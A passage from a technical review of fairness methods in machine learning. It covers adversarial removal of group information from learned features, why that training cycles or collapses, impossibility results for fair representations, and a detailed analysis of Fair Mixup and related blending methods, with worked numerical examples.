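Attackers could recover race even from the encodings of tweets the encoder was trained on. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest, accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%. For the sentiment task, the attacker predicted race with 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen.

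Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, covering eight methods and six datasets. They fitted attackers about 110,000 times, using software that automatically searches many kinds of model and settings. The attackers often predicted the group well above chance from features produced by gradient reversal and other deterministic methods, even at high fairness weights. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, gradient reversal produced fair decisions from features that still revealed the group. Methods that add randomness to the features or round them coarsely brought the attackers close to chance at high weights.

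Cerrato and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If every layer of a deterministic network maps different inputs to different features, the features keep all the information about the group. They derive this for one-to-one activation functions, such as tanh, and list exceptions such as ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. But whatever the activation function, a layer can also discard an input by giving it a weight of zero. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that such networks can never remove the information, though it helps explain why they often don't.

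### Why training cycles, diverges or collapses

An attacker can succeed where an identical adversary failed because the attacker trains on a frozen encoder, while the adversary trains on one that keeps changing. A game with two numbers shows what can go wrong.

Let w be group 1's average score minus group 0's, and let u be how strongly the adversary treats a high score as a sign of group 1. Suppose the adversary's loss is −uw, so the adversary does well when u and w have the same sign. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.1w to u and subtracts 0.1u from w.

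If training starts with w = 1 and u = 0, the adversary learns that high scores indicate group 1, and the predictor responds by reducing w. After about 16 steps w is close to zero, but u has grown to about 1.1, which pushes the predictor into favouring group 0. The adversary then has to learn the reverse rule. A full cycle takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further from the fair solution, where w and u are both zero. If the two models take turns instead of updating together, the cycles stop growing, but training still doesn't settle.

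This game does not converge, though it satisfies every other premise of the convergence proof, so those premises do not guarantee convergence. The adversary can also look fooled throughout, because its advantage, uw, is positive for half of the cycle and negative for the other half, and averages about zero. When w is largest, u is near zero, so a developer who stopped training there would have an adversary at chance and a predictor at its most unfair. Real training involves many more weights and a task loss, but the same lag between the two models could explain much of what Elazar and Goldberg found.

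A second cause of divergence is that log loss has no upper limit. If the adversary treats high scores as a sign of group 1, the predictor can keep raising the adversary's loss by giving group 0 ever higher scores. A larger fairness weight makes these steps bigger. In tests on tweets, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, found that differences in error rates shrank as the weight rose from 0.01 to about 1, but grew again once it passed about 16.

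Training can also collapse to a predictor that gives everyone the same score. An adversary can't learn anything about the group from identical scores, and when the fairness weight is large, the penalty for revealing the group can outweigh the first small gains on the task. When Elazar and Goldberg set the weight to 5, their sentiment classifier never rose above 50% accuracy in the race experiment. Sentiment and race were unrelated in that dataset, so a perfect sentiment classifier would have revealed nothing about race. Fairness therefore did not require the low accuracy, which was a failure of training.

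### Larger, more numerous and more varied adversaries

Strengthening the adversary did not reliably help in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. They tried larger adversaries, with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, but no size worked best across tasks. When the task was sentiment and the protected attribute was race, none beat the original. Periodically resetting the adversary's weights did not help either.

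Using several adversaries at once worked somewhat better. On sentiment and race, the attacker's accuracy was 57.4% with two adversaries, slightly worse than with one, but fell to 54.8% with five. But training was less stable. With five adversaries, the task classifier stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten it never learned the task.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn argued that adversaries that differ only in their random starting weights tend to learn the same thing. They added a penalty for overlap between the adversaries' hidden features, so that each had to identify the group in a different way. The task was again predicting sentiment, but in the training data 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. The test data were balanced. The table shows averages over ten runs, with differences in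 percentage points.

| Training | Difference in true positive rates | Difference in true negative rates | Group recovered from features | Group recovered from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three varied adversaries | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The diverse adversaries left the smallest differences in error rates, and the results varied about half as much between runs. But true negative rates still differed between groups by almost 25 points, which is a large gap, and the features revealed the group almost as clearly as before. This is partly because the tweets first passed through a pretrained encoder that the researchers did not update.

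The result also depends on the attacker. The same experiments included iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly removes whatever a linear classifier can use to predict the group. A linear attacker then identified the group correctly only 66.6% of the time. But *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on similar data with a neural network attacker, which was correct 86.7% of the time.

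Testing a finite set of adversaries cannot rule out a better one. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) avoids this problem by using invertible networks, which make it possible to calculate how likely each feature value is in each group. These probabilities give an upper limit of (1 + Δ)/2 on any adversary's accuracy, where Δ measures how far apart the two groups' features are. If Δ is 0.1, no adversary can be right more than 55% of the time.

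### Whether recoverable features matter for one task

For a single fixed task, features that reveal group membership do not make the decisions unfair if the predictor cancels out the group information, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' constructed example.

Shen and colleagues found that a model's features can be fair when its predictions are not, and the reverse. They compared eight methods on classifying tweet sentiment and on predicting which of 28 professions an online biography describes. Here are four of the methods, with the gap in true positive rates averaged over outcome classes.

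| Method | Tweets: gap | Tweets: group recovered | Biographies: gap | Biographies: group recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8 | 87.9% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| Varied adversaries | 9.6 | 78.8% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| Group label added to the features | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 | 100% |
| Features trained to mix the groups | 11.9 | 54.2% | 15.7 | 76.3% |

Adding the group label to the features, together with balanced training, made the group fully recoverable but produced nearly the smallest gaps. Training the features to mix the groups hid the group best, but on the biographies it left a larger gap than ordinary training. Across methods, the correlation between the two kinds of fairness (hiding the group and keeping gaps small) was 0.07 on tweets and −0.22 on biographies. These correlations come from only eight methods with five runs each and concern equality of opportunity, which hiding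 the group from the features does not guarantee.

*Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks* (2022) reports a different pattern. For every model tested on a credit dataset, discrimination was higher when the group could be recovered more accurately. The results may differ because Shen and colleagues deliberately included some methods that were not designed to hide the group. Either way, a developer with one task should measure the gap in the final scores or decisions, because an attacker's accuracy on the features is a poor substitute.

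### What hidden features can promise other users

Being able to recover the group from the features is a bigger problem when other people will use them, because later classifiers may be stronger than the adversary used in training. Madras and colleagues' limit on the gap of those classifiers depends on the score of the best possible adversary, not the training one. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) warn in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that later users with more powerful models may recover the group, which also makes it hard for an auditor to certify the features as safe.

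Even features that hide group membership perfectly in one population don't guarantee fairness in another. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that any classifier that does not give everyone the same answer violates demographic parity badly in some population. The proof constructs such a population from only the people the classifier accepts in one group and the people it rejects in the other, so the acceptance rates differ by 100 percentage points. For the lender, this would be a branch where all group 0 applicants resemble the group 0 members it approved elsewhere, and all group 1 applicants resemble the group 1 members it rejected. Real populations differ less sharply, but applicants do vary between bank branches, and between university courses and years.

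Equalized odds is even harder to guarantee because it depends on each task's outcome labels. Lechner and colleagues consider features that allow perfect predictions on two tasks in the same population, where the tasks are neither identical nor exact opposites. If every classifier built on these features satisfies equalized odds on both tasks, the groups must have equal base rates on both. The perfect classifier for each task must also satisfy equalized odds on the other, so each combination of the two outcomes must be equally common in both groups.

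These results are consistent with those of Madras and colleagues, who reduced the average gap on ten insurance-claim tasks. All ten tasks used patients from the same dataset, the predictions were imperfect, and the gap shrank but did not disappear.

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) identify a conflict between removing group information and predictive performance. They call hidden features effective if they remove group information that ordinary training would have used, and harmless if they keep everything in the inputs that helps predict the outcome in deployment. With ideal training and unlimited data, ordinary training uses group information only if it helps predict the outcome in the training data. If the training and deployment populations are the same, that information also helps in deployment,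 so effective features can't be harmless.

Together, the two sets of results mean that a developer cannot have both a guarantee of demographic parity for later users and no loss of accuracy from hiding the group. The guarantee holds only if the population stays the same, but the loss can be avoided only if the population changes so that group information no longer helps predict the outcome.

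## Fair Mixup: penalising change between blended groups

Like gap regularisation, Fair Mixup adds a fixed formula to the training loss. The developer trains one model without an adversary, which avoids the cycles that two competing models can fall into. Gap regularisation compares the average scores of the two groups. Fair Mixup also blends examples from one group with examples from the other in varying proportions, and penalises any change in the average score as the proportions change.

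### Ordinary mixup and what Fair Mixup changes

Mixup was not designed for fairness. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed it to make neural networks less prone to memorising their training examples. It takes two training examples at random, picks a weight t between 0 and 1, and averages both the inputs and the outcome labels:

blended input = (1 − t) × first input + t × second input

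blended label = (1 − t) × first label + t × second label

Suppose the lender blends an applicant who earns $60,000 and repaid with one who earns $40,000 and defaulted. With t = 0.25, the artificial applicant earns $55,000 and has an outcome label of 0.75. The model trains on such blends instead of the real examples, so its score tends to change at a steady rate from one example to the other. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, mixup cut one network's test error from 5.6% to 4.2%.

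The weight is drawn from a Beta distribution controlled by one parameter. When the parameter is 1, every weight is equally likely. When it is between 0.1 and 0.4, the range that helped on the larger ImageNet dataset, most blends are close to one of the two real examples.

Chuang and Mroueh made two changes. Every pair now has one person from each group, so a blend lies somewhere between the groups. And the blends enter only the fairness penalty, while the prediction loss still uses real people and their real outcome labels:

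average prediction loss on real examples + λ × path penalty

Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2024) describe the same division in their study of the method, *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*. Fair Mixup's predictor never has to predict an outcome for an artificial person, although Chuang and Mroueh call the method a form of data augmentation, which usually means adding artificial examples to the training data.

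### The path and its penalty

Take a person x₀ from group 0 and a person x₁ from group 1. Their blend in proportion t is (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁. Let μ(t) be the average score over all such cross-group pairs when t is the same for every pair. At t = 0 each blend is simply the person from group 0, so μ(0) is that group's average score, and μ(1) is the average for group 1. (Chuang and Mroueh's mixup formula runs the other way, from group 1 to group 0, which does not affect the penalty.)

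For the ten loan applicants, μ(0) is 0.64 and μ(1) is 0.42. For t between 0 and 1, μ(t) depends on how the model scores synthetic applicants made by blending the two groups.

The total change in μ is the integral of its slope, μ′(t), so the demographic parity gap can be written as

ΔDP = |μ(1) − μ(0)| = |∫₀¹ μ′(t) dt|

The path penalty puts the absolute value inside the integral:

path penalty = ∫₀¹ |μ′(t)| dt

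The path penalty adds together the sizes of the rises and falls in the average score, whereas in the gap a rise can cancel a later fall. On a graph of μ against t, the penalty is the total vertical distance covered, not the length of the drawn line, although Chuang and Mroueh call it an arc length.

An extreme case shows the difference between the gap and the path penalty. Suppose the only feature, x, is 0 for everyone in group 0 and 1 for everyone in group 1, and the model is f(x) = 4x(1 − x). Both groups score 0, so the gap is 0. A blend has x = t, so μ(t) = 4t(1 − t), which rises from 0 to 1 at t = 1/2 and falls back to 0. Its slope, 4 − 8t, integrates to 1 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second, so the gap formula gives |1 − 1| = 0 and the path penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. Gap regularisation would not penalise this model, whereas Fair Mixup would flatten the curve.

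The path penalty can't be smaller than the gap, so reducing the penalty to zero also closes the gap. If the loan applicants' average score falls steadily from 0.64 to 0.42, the penalty is 0.22, the same as the gap. If the average first rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.42, the penalty is 0.06 + 0.28 = 0.34.

The two penalties are therefore equal whenever the average score moves in only one direction along the path. In that case, Fair Mixup is gap regularisation with a noisier estimate of the gap. It adds a distinct penalty only where the score reverses direction. Chuang and Mroueh found such reversals on the Jigsaw comments, where ordinary training, gap regularisation and adversarial debiasing all produced paths shaped like an upside-down U.

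The paper's analysis of a simplified linear model with squared penalties leads to a similar conclusion. Gap regularisation suppresses only the direction that separates the two groups' average features. As t goes from 0 to 1, the average features of the blends trace a curve between those two averages, and Fair Mixup suppresses every direction in which the curve moves. If the features are the raw inputs, the curve is a straight line, so there is only one direction to suppress and the two methods produce the same classifier.

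Fair Mixup also shares a weakness with gap regularisation, because both depend only on averages. When a linear model gives both groups the same average score, that average stays constant along the path between them and the penalty is zero, even if a threshold would accept far more people from one group.

### Computing the slope

The definition of μ(t) involves every possible pair and every value of t, but the slope has a simple form. By the chain rule, when t changes slightly, the score of a blend changes at the rate

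∇f(blend) · (x₁ − x₀)

The gradient ∇f(blend) lists how fast the score changes as each input feature increases. The difference x₁ − x₀ lists how fast each feature changes as t increases. Multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding the results gives the rate at which the score changes with t for one pair, and μ′(t) is the average of this rate over pairs.

Suppose the lender uses income and debts, both in tens of thousands of dollars. The person from group 0 has (6, 1), the person from group 1 has (4, 2), and t is 0.25, so their blend is (5.5, 1.25). If the score's gradient there is (0.05, −0.10), the rate is 0.05 × (−2) + (−0.10) × 1 = −0.20, so the score is falling as the blend moves towards group 1.

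If a second pair has a rate of +0.14, the average is −0.03 and the penalty at this value of t is 0.03. The absolute value comes after the averaging, so large changes for individual pairs can cancel out. Fair Mixup therefore does not provide individual fairness.

### One training batch

For demographic parity, training on one batch goes as follows:

1. Draw equal numbers of real examples from the two groups and pair them across groups.
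2. Score the real examples and compute the prediction loss from their outcome labels.
3. Draw one value of t between 0 and 1.
4. Blend every pair in that proportion.
5. Score the blends and compute the gradient of each score with respect to the blended inputs.
6. Multiply each gradient by the difference between the two people in the pair, average the results over the pairs and take the absolute value.
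7. Multiply this penalty by λ, add the prediction loss and adjust the model's weights to lower the total.

Step 7 requires more computation than usual because the penalty contains a gradient with respect to the inputs, and training has to differentiate that gradient with respect to the weights. Standard software can do this by backpropagating through a calculation that itself used backpropagation.

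Chuang and Mroueh say they draw only one t per batch because ordinary mixup does so, it works well and it saves computation. The choice makes little difference in ordinary mixup, where Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, found that one weight per batch performed as well as a separate weight for each example. In Fair Mixup, however, giving each pair its own t would change what the penalty measures. The average in step 6 would then combine slopes from all along the path to estimate μ(1) − μ(0), and its absolute value would estimate the ordinary gap.

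With the hump-shaped model, for example, if each pair has a separate t, the positive slopes below 0.5 cancel the negative slopes above it, and the penalty is close to zero. With one t per batch, the penalty is 3.2 when t is 0.1, zero when t is 0.5 and 3.2 when t is 0.9. Over many batches it averages 2, which is the correct value. For a steadier estimate, a developer can use several values of t per batch, as long as they take the absolute value separately for each.

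The values of t should also be spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the integral gives every part of the path the same weight. If t is drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters well below 1, as is common in ordinary mixup, the penalty mostly measures the slope close to the real groups and could miss a hump in the middle. Even with evenly spread values, each batch contains only some of the possible pairs, so the estimated slope is noisy. The absolute value of a noisy estimate tends to be too large, so even a flat path usually gets a small penalty.

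### The equalized odds version

For equalized odds, both people in a pair must have the same outcome label. The lender blends repayers in group 0 with repayers in group 1, and does the same for defaulters. This creates two paths, and their penalties are added together. In the loan example, the average score goes from 0.80 to 0.60 among repayers and from 0.40 to 0.30 among defaulters, so the penalty is at least 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, which is the equalized odds gap. For equality of opportunity, a developer would keep only the path for the chosen outcome class.

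A perfect predictor has an equalized odds gap of zero, but its path penalty can still be positive. The predictor gives every real repayer a score of 1, but a blend of two repayers may look like a defaulter and get a low score. The score then dips in the middle of the path, and flattening that dip can conflict with accurate prediction. How often this happens depends on whether the blends resemble real people.

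### Blending tables, faces and text

On the Adult data, Chuang and Mroueh blended the inputs directly. They encoded each category as a separate column, with 1 for people who belong to it and 0 for everyone else, so the midpoint between a nurse and an electrician has 0.5 in both columns. They sorted continuous attributes into bands and encoded them the same way. If age is one of them, the midpoint between a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old is half in one age band and half in another, rather than a 40-year-old. No real person has such a row, so the model's scores for these rows affect nobody directly. The penalty is useful only to the extent that reducing the change in those scores also brings the scores of real people in the two groups closer together.

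Averaging the pixels of two face photographs produces something like a double exposure, which looks unlike any photograph in CelebA. Chuang and Mroueh therefore also used *manifold mixup*, which blends a network's internal features instead of its inputs.

In Verma and colleagues' original version, each training step runs two batches of examples through the network up to a randomly chosen layer. It blends their features and outcome labels there, passes the blended features through the remaining layers and updates all the weights, including those before the blend. On CIFAR-10, one network had a test error of 4.83% without mixup, 3.82% when blending inputs and 2.95% when blending features.

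Fair Mixup blends features as this method does, but it does not blend labels. If g is the encoder, the rate for one pair becomes the gradient of the score with respect to the blended features, multiplied by g(x₁) − g(x₀). The path still starts and ends at the real groups, so the gap does not change, but the path penalty can change because the points in between are different.

If the encoder is trained along with the rest of the network, the penalty can fall because the later layers make the score less sensitive to the difference between the groups, or because the encoder makes the groups' features more alike. A feature adversary also encourages more similar features, but in Fair Mixup this similarity lowers the penalty only where it changes the average score.

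For CelebA, Chuang and Mroueh used manifold mixup, which blends a network's internal features instead of its inputs. They blended the features just before the average-pooling layer of ResNet-18, an image network. Because this layer only takes averages, blending the 512 numbers it outputs would give the same result. Earlier work they cite found that moving between two sets of internal features corresponds to smooth, meaningful changes in the input. They did not use manifold mixup on Adult because they judged their two-layer network too shallow to produce meaningful features.

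Text can't be blended word by word, since there is nothing halfway between two words. For the Jigsaw comments, Chuang and Mroueh used BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each comment into a vector of 768 numbers, and then trained a three-layer network on those vectors. A blend is a weighted average of the vector for a comment that mentions Black people and the vector for one that mentions Asian people, and it need not correspond to any sentence. Chuang and Mroueh point out that this counts as either kind of mixup, because the vectors are both the inputs of the small network and the internal features of a larger one that starts with BERT.

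### Methods that resemble Fair Mixup

Several other fairness methods blend examples without a path penalty, and results for one are weak evidence about the others. The simplest applies ordinary mixup to pairs from different groups and trains the model to predict the blended labels. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) includes this approach on the grounds that it smooths decision boundaries and makes the model less overconfident about features associated with one group.

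Training on blended labels does not require the groups to have equal scores, though. In the loan example the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so the average label of a blend falls in a straight line from 0.6 to 0.4 as t increases. If a model fits those labels well, its average score changes smoothly along the path, but the gap between the groups is still 0.2. Fair Mixup for demographic parity would penalise that change.

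The result is different if both people in each pair have the same outcome label. Halevy and colleagues built a version like this to separate the effect of blending from the effect of the fairness penalty. Its training loss is the prediction loss on real examples plus a weighted prediction loss on the blends. A blend of two repayers has a label of 1 wherever it lies on the path, so training favours a flat path at the correct label within each outcome class, whereas Fair Mixup's penalty would be just as low if every repayer and every blend of repayers scored 0.7 instead of 1. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that blending only examples with the same label did not produce mixup's usual accuracy gains.

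*Data Augmentation via Subgroup Mixup for Improving Fairness* (2023) adds blends to the dataset before training. The developer chooses a source subgroup, such as repayers in group 1, and a target subgroup that differs in group, outcome or both. The algorithm picks a person from the source and blends them with each of their nearest neighbours in the target. Each blend gets the outcome and group labels of whichever person it is closer to, so the new rows have the same format as the original data. Any classifier can then train on the enlarged dataset, including a random forest, which has no gradients and so could not use Fair Mixup's penalty.

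The best choice of subgroups depends on the problem. In simulations with neural networks where one group was much smaller than the other, subgroup mixup blended people within the smaller group who had different outcomes, and was fairer than Fair Mixup. When positive outcomes were rare, it blended people across groups who had the same outcome, and was more accurate than Fair Mixup at similar fairness. When a single subgroup was very small, Fair Mixup reached higher fairness but lost accuracy, while subgroup mixup kept its accuracy. Modest differences don't mean much, because the simulations used small artificial datasets with five random versions of each, and the blending setting was the one that gave the highest sum of accuracy and fairness. The one test on real data, predicting which of 20,100 law students would pass the bar exam, blended students only within the same racial group, so subgroup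 mixup's success there is not evidence for blending across groups.

*GroupMixNorm Layer for Learning Fair Models* (Pandey, Rai and colleagues, 2023) adds a layer to the network that blends the groups' statistics instead of creating artificial people. For each internal feature, the layer computes the mean and standard deviation of each group in the batch and takes a weighted average of the two means and of the two standard deviations. It then rescales everyone's values so that both groups have the blended mean and standard deviation.

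Suppose a feature has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in group 0, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 in group 1. With equal weights, the blended mean is 3 and the blended standard deviation is 1.5. Someone in group 0 with a value of 5 and someone in group 1 with a value of 4 are both one standard deviation above their group's mean, so the layer maps both values to 4.5. The later layers can no longer use the difference in means or spreads to predict the outcome. Pandey and colleagues draw the weight from a Beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.1. About four in five draws fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so in most batches one group takes on nearly the other group's statistics.

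The layer adds nothing to the loss and has no fairness weight, so it produces a single model instead of a trade-off curve. It is switched off after training, so the deployed model does not need group labels. Differences between the groups' features can then return, and the method depends on the network having learned not to rely on them. On Adult, Pandey and colleagues report an average precision of 0.77 with all three of their fairness gaps below 0.03, which is better than they obtained with Fair Mixup or adversarial debiasing. However, they measured gaps in decisions, while Fair Mixup is trained to reduce gaps in average scores.

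| Method | What it blends | Outcome label of a blend | Where the blend is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixup | Random pairs | Weighted average | Prediction loss |
| Fair Mixup | Pairs from different groups | Not used in the loss | Path penalty |
| Mixup across groups | Pairs from different groups | Weighted average | Prediction loss |
| Subgroup mixup | A person and near neighbours in a chosen subgroup | Label of the closer person | Training data |
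| GroupMixNorm | Groups' feature means and standard deviations | No artificial people | Inside the network, during training |

*AFed* (2025) stays closer to Chuang and Mroueh's idea. It is for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. The organisations jointly train a generator that produces artificial features for either group and mix its output with their real data. Training then requires the model's predictions on cross-group blends to stay the same as t changes, as in Fair Mixup.

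## Does a smooth path between groups mean fairness on new data?

Training can only close the gap between groups in the training data. Chuang and Mroueh argue that this gap can reopen on new people, and that keeping the average score steady along the path between groups makes this less likely. Their clearest evidence comes from Adult, where they drew trade-off curves for both training and test data. Gap regularisation had the better curve on the training data, as expected of a method that minimises the gap directly. On the test data, Fair Mixup did better for demographic parity and slightly better for equalized odds. With the equalized odds penalty, it also had higher average precision than ordinary training.

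This reversal supports the first half of the argument, that gap regularisation can overfit. It supports the second half less strongly, because any penalty that fits the training data less tightly could produce the same pattern. Chuang and Mroueh do not prove a limit on the gap for new people, and they leave for future work the question of how to estimate how well fairness carries over to them.

### Why a closed gap can reopen

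One cause is chance. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, the measured difference between the group averages has a standard error of 0.042 with 100 people per group and 0.004 with 10,000. Training favours any weights that make the measured gap small, including weights for which a chance difference cancels a real one.

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on COMPAS in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*. The gap was larger on test data than on training data for ordinary training and for all three fairness penalties they tried, especially with few training examples. Some penalties doubled the difference between the test and training gaps compared with ordinary training.

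The other cause is memorisation. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) describes deep networks for medical images and face recognition that fitted their training data so closely that they appeared fair on it. On test data, the networks trained with fairness penalties could be less fair than those trained without them. *OxonFair* (2024) reports that decision trees and random forests with default settings can also reach zero error on standard tabular training data. A perfect fit makes the equalized odds gap zero on the training data, so gap regularisation has nothing to correct.

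The path penalty can still have an effect in that situation, because the score may dip below 1 for blends of two repayers even if every real repayer scores 1. Penalising the dip pushes training towards a smoother model, which could plausibly help on new data. But this explanation applies mainly to equalized odds, where Fair Mixup's advantage on Adult was smallest.

Blending doesn't add new people to the training data. The path runs between the averages of the two training groups, so if those averages are unrepresentative by chance, even a perfectly flat path has that sampling error.

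An independent comparison in *FAIRER* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which also proposed its own method, gave mixed results. On Adult, Fair Mixup was fairer than gap regularisation at similar average precision. On a credit dataset with only 500 training examples, it gave the best demographic parity results of all the methods tested, including the one *FAIRER* proposed. That fits the overfitting argument, since chance matters most in small samples. But at identifying wavy hair in CelebA photographs, gap regularisation was slightly fairer, even though Fair Mixup had trained for twice as many passes through the data. Chuang and Mroueh had found a clear advantage for Fair Mixup on the same task with a different network.

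Another, much simpler way to reduce the gap on new data is to draw half of every batch from each group. Laakom and colleagues did this after deriving an upper limit on how far the gap can grow between training and test data. For a fixed number of examples, the group-size term in that limit is smallest when the groups are equally large. The table shows the test gap for gap regularisation on COMPAS, with and without balanced batches.

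| Protected attribute | Training examples | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 250 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| Sex | 2,500 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| Race | 250 | 0.053 | 0.045 |
| Race | 2,500 | 0.017 | 0.005 |

The comparison covers only the gap, so balancing may have reduced accuracy. Balancing probably doesn't explain Fair Mixup's advantage on Adult, because Chuang and Mroueh describe balanced batches for that whole experiment. But if a study compared Fair Mixup on balanced batches with gap regularisation on unbalanced ones, an improvement from the sampling could look like an effect of the path.

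### When the path penalty adds anything

If the average score rises by a total of R along the path and falls by a total of F, the path penalty is R + F and the gap is |R − F|. The penalty therefore exceeds the gap by twice the smaller of R and F, and the two are equal if the score moves in only one direction.

In that case, a small change to the model's weights changes both penalties by the same amount, so the two methods push the model in the same direction on average.

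For the "attractive" task on CelebA, Chuang and Mroueh plotted the average score along the path in feature space and found that it was almost a straight line. The two penalties are nearly equal on such a path, yet Fair Mixup with blended features had the smallest gap. Removing reversals can't explain that result unless the reversals occurred earlier in training or only on the training images.

Noise in each batch's estimate is another possible explanation, because it usually produces a small penalty even when the path is flat. If the true average slope is zero and the slopes for individual pairs have a standard deviation of s, the penalty from n pairs will average about 0.8s/√n, which is 0.04 when s is 0.5 and n is 100. Training can reduce this penalty by making the individual slopes smaller, which makes the model less sensitive to changes in its inputs.

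Chuang and Mroueh point out that penalising a model's sensitivity to its inputs is a common regularisation technique. Part of Fair Mixup's gain may therefore come from ordinary regularisation that has little to do with groups. A useful control would apply the same penalty to pairs chosen without regard to group, but none of the paper's baselines does this.

Chuang and Mroueh also note that models with flatter paths have smaller gaps. This is partly true by definition, because the gap is the difference in height between the two ends of the path, so a path with a large gap can't be flat. A better test would take models with equal gaps on the training data and check whether those with flatter paths had smaller gaps on test data. In their plots for Adult, they instead matched the models by average precision.

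Jigsaw provides better evidence for the path itself. The baselines' average scores rose and then fell along the path, so the two penalties differed there. Fair Mixup produced a nearly straight path and the smallest gap.

### What the closed-form solutions add

The exact solutions for Chuang and Mroueh's simplified linear model show where the two methods differ. The model turns each input x into a fixed list of features Φ(x) and computes the score v · Φ(x), where v is the list of weights to learn. Let d be the average features of positive examples minus those of negative examples, and let δ be the difference between the two groups' average features. Gap regularisation chooses v to minimise

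−v · d + (λ₁/2)(v · δ)² + (λ₂/2)|v|²

The first term rewards separating the outcomes, the second penalises the squared gap and the third keeps the weights small. Setting the gradient to zero gives (λ₁δδᵀ + λ₂I)v = d, where I is the identity matrix, and the solution is

v = (1/λ₂) × [d − (δ · d)/(|δ|² + λ₂/λ₁) × δ]

A large λ₁ removes nearly all of the part of d that lies along δ.

For Fair Mixup, let m(t) be the average features of the blends at point t on the path, and let m′(t) be the rate at which they change. The solution has the same form, but a matrix D takes the place of δδᵀ:

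v = (λ₁D + λ₂I)⁻¹d, where D = ∫₀¹ m′(t)m′(t)ᵀ dt

D measures how far and in which directions the average features move along the path. The inverse shrinks the model's weights in those directions. This is equivalent to changing how the classifier measures distance between people, so that two people count as close together if they differ mainly in a direction where the blends move a lot.

The average of m′(t) over the path is δ, the difference between the groups' average features, so D equals δδᵀ plus the covariance of m′(t), which measures how much m′(t) varies along the path. If Φ is linear, m′(t) is constant, so the covariance is zero, D equals δδᵀ, and the two methods give the same classifier.

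An example with two features shows what happens otherwise. The first feature is linear and averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The second is x², where x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 in both groups. Its average is 0.67 in each group but 0.33 halfway along the path. Suppose both features separate the outcomes equally well, so d = (1, 1), with λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 1.

| Method | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature |
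|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gap regularisation | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Fair Mixup | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Both methods suppress the first feature, which separates the groups. Only Fair Mixup suppresses the second, which does not.

The analysis somewhat overstates the difference between the methods, because it squares the slope before averaging it along the path. Suppose the average score falls by 0.22. The squared penalty is 0.048 if the score falls steadily and 0.097 if the whole fall happens in half the path. Fair Mixup's own penalty is 0.22 in both cases. The solutions also treat the groups' average features as known, so they can't explain why a gap would reopen on new people.

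### Blends that misrepresent both groups

The second feature in the example shows a problem with blending. Suppose x is a patient's blood pressure, coded as −1 for low, 0 for normal and 1 for high. Both low and high pressure signal illness, so a model that gives each patient a score of x² is always right. Blood pressure has the same distribution in both groups, so the model's scores do too.

But its path penalty is 0.67. Blending a patient with low pressure and one with high pressure produces a patient with normal pressure, so the average score falls from 0.67 to 0.33 and then returns to 0.67. Fair Mixup would penalise this model even if a coin toss had decided each patient's group. The equalized odds version has the same problem, because it would also blend sick patients with low pressure and sick patients with high pressure.

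This blend is a possible person, but blends are less varied than the people in either group. Other blends, such as the half nurse, half electrician, describe nobody. Li and colleagues suggest that unrealistic images may explain why Fair Mixup did slightly worse than gap regularisation on CelebA.

Besides blending internal features, Chuang and Mroueh suggest using generative models or *optimal transport*. Optimal transport finds the path that moves one group's distribution to the other's with the least total change. In the blood pressure example, it would match each patient with someone in the other group with the same pressure. The average score would then stay constant along the path, and the penalty would be zero.

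### Equal averages and unequal decisions

The path can also be flat when there is a real disparity between the groups. In Chuang and Mroueh's example, 60% of one group scores 1 and the rest score 0, while everyone in the other group scores 0.6. The averages match, so a linear model has a path penalty of zero. But no threshold between 0 and 1 gives the groups equal acceptance rates. The rates are 60% and 100% at a threshold of 0.5, and 60% and 0% at 0.7.

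*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) explains that equal averages across groups are enough for demographic parity when predictions are yes-or-no, but are a weaker condition than independence when predictions can take many values, as Fair Mixup's scores can.

An adversary receives each person's score, so a flexible one could identify everyone's group in this example by predicting the second group for a score of 0.6 and the first group for a score of 0 or 1. A linear adversary would fail to detect the disparity unless it sharpened the scores first, as Zhang and colleagues' adversary does on the Adult dataset.

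Despite this problem, Fair Mixup had the best trade-off for demographic parity on Adult when Chuang and Mroueh averaged the gap in decisions over nine thresholds. For equalized odds, it performed about as well as gap regularisation and did better only where the gap was small.

### Many groups and a different measure of fairness

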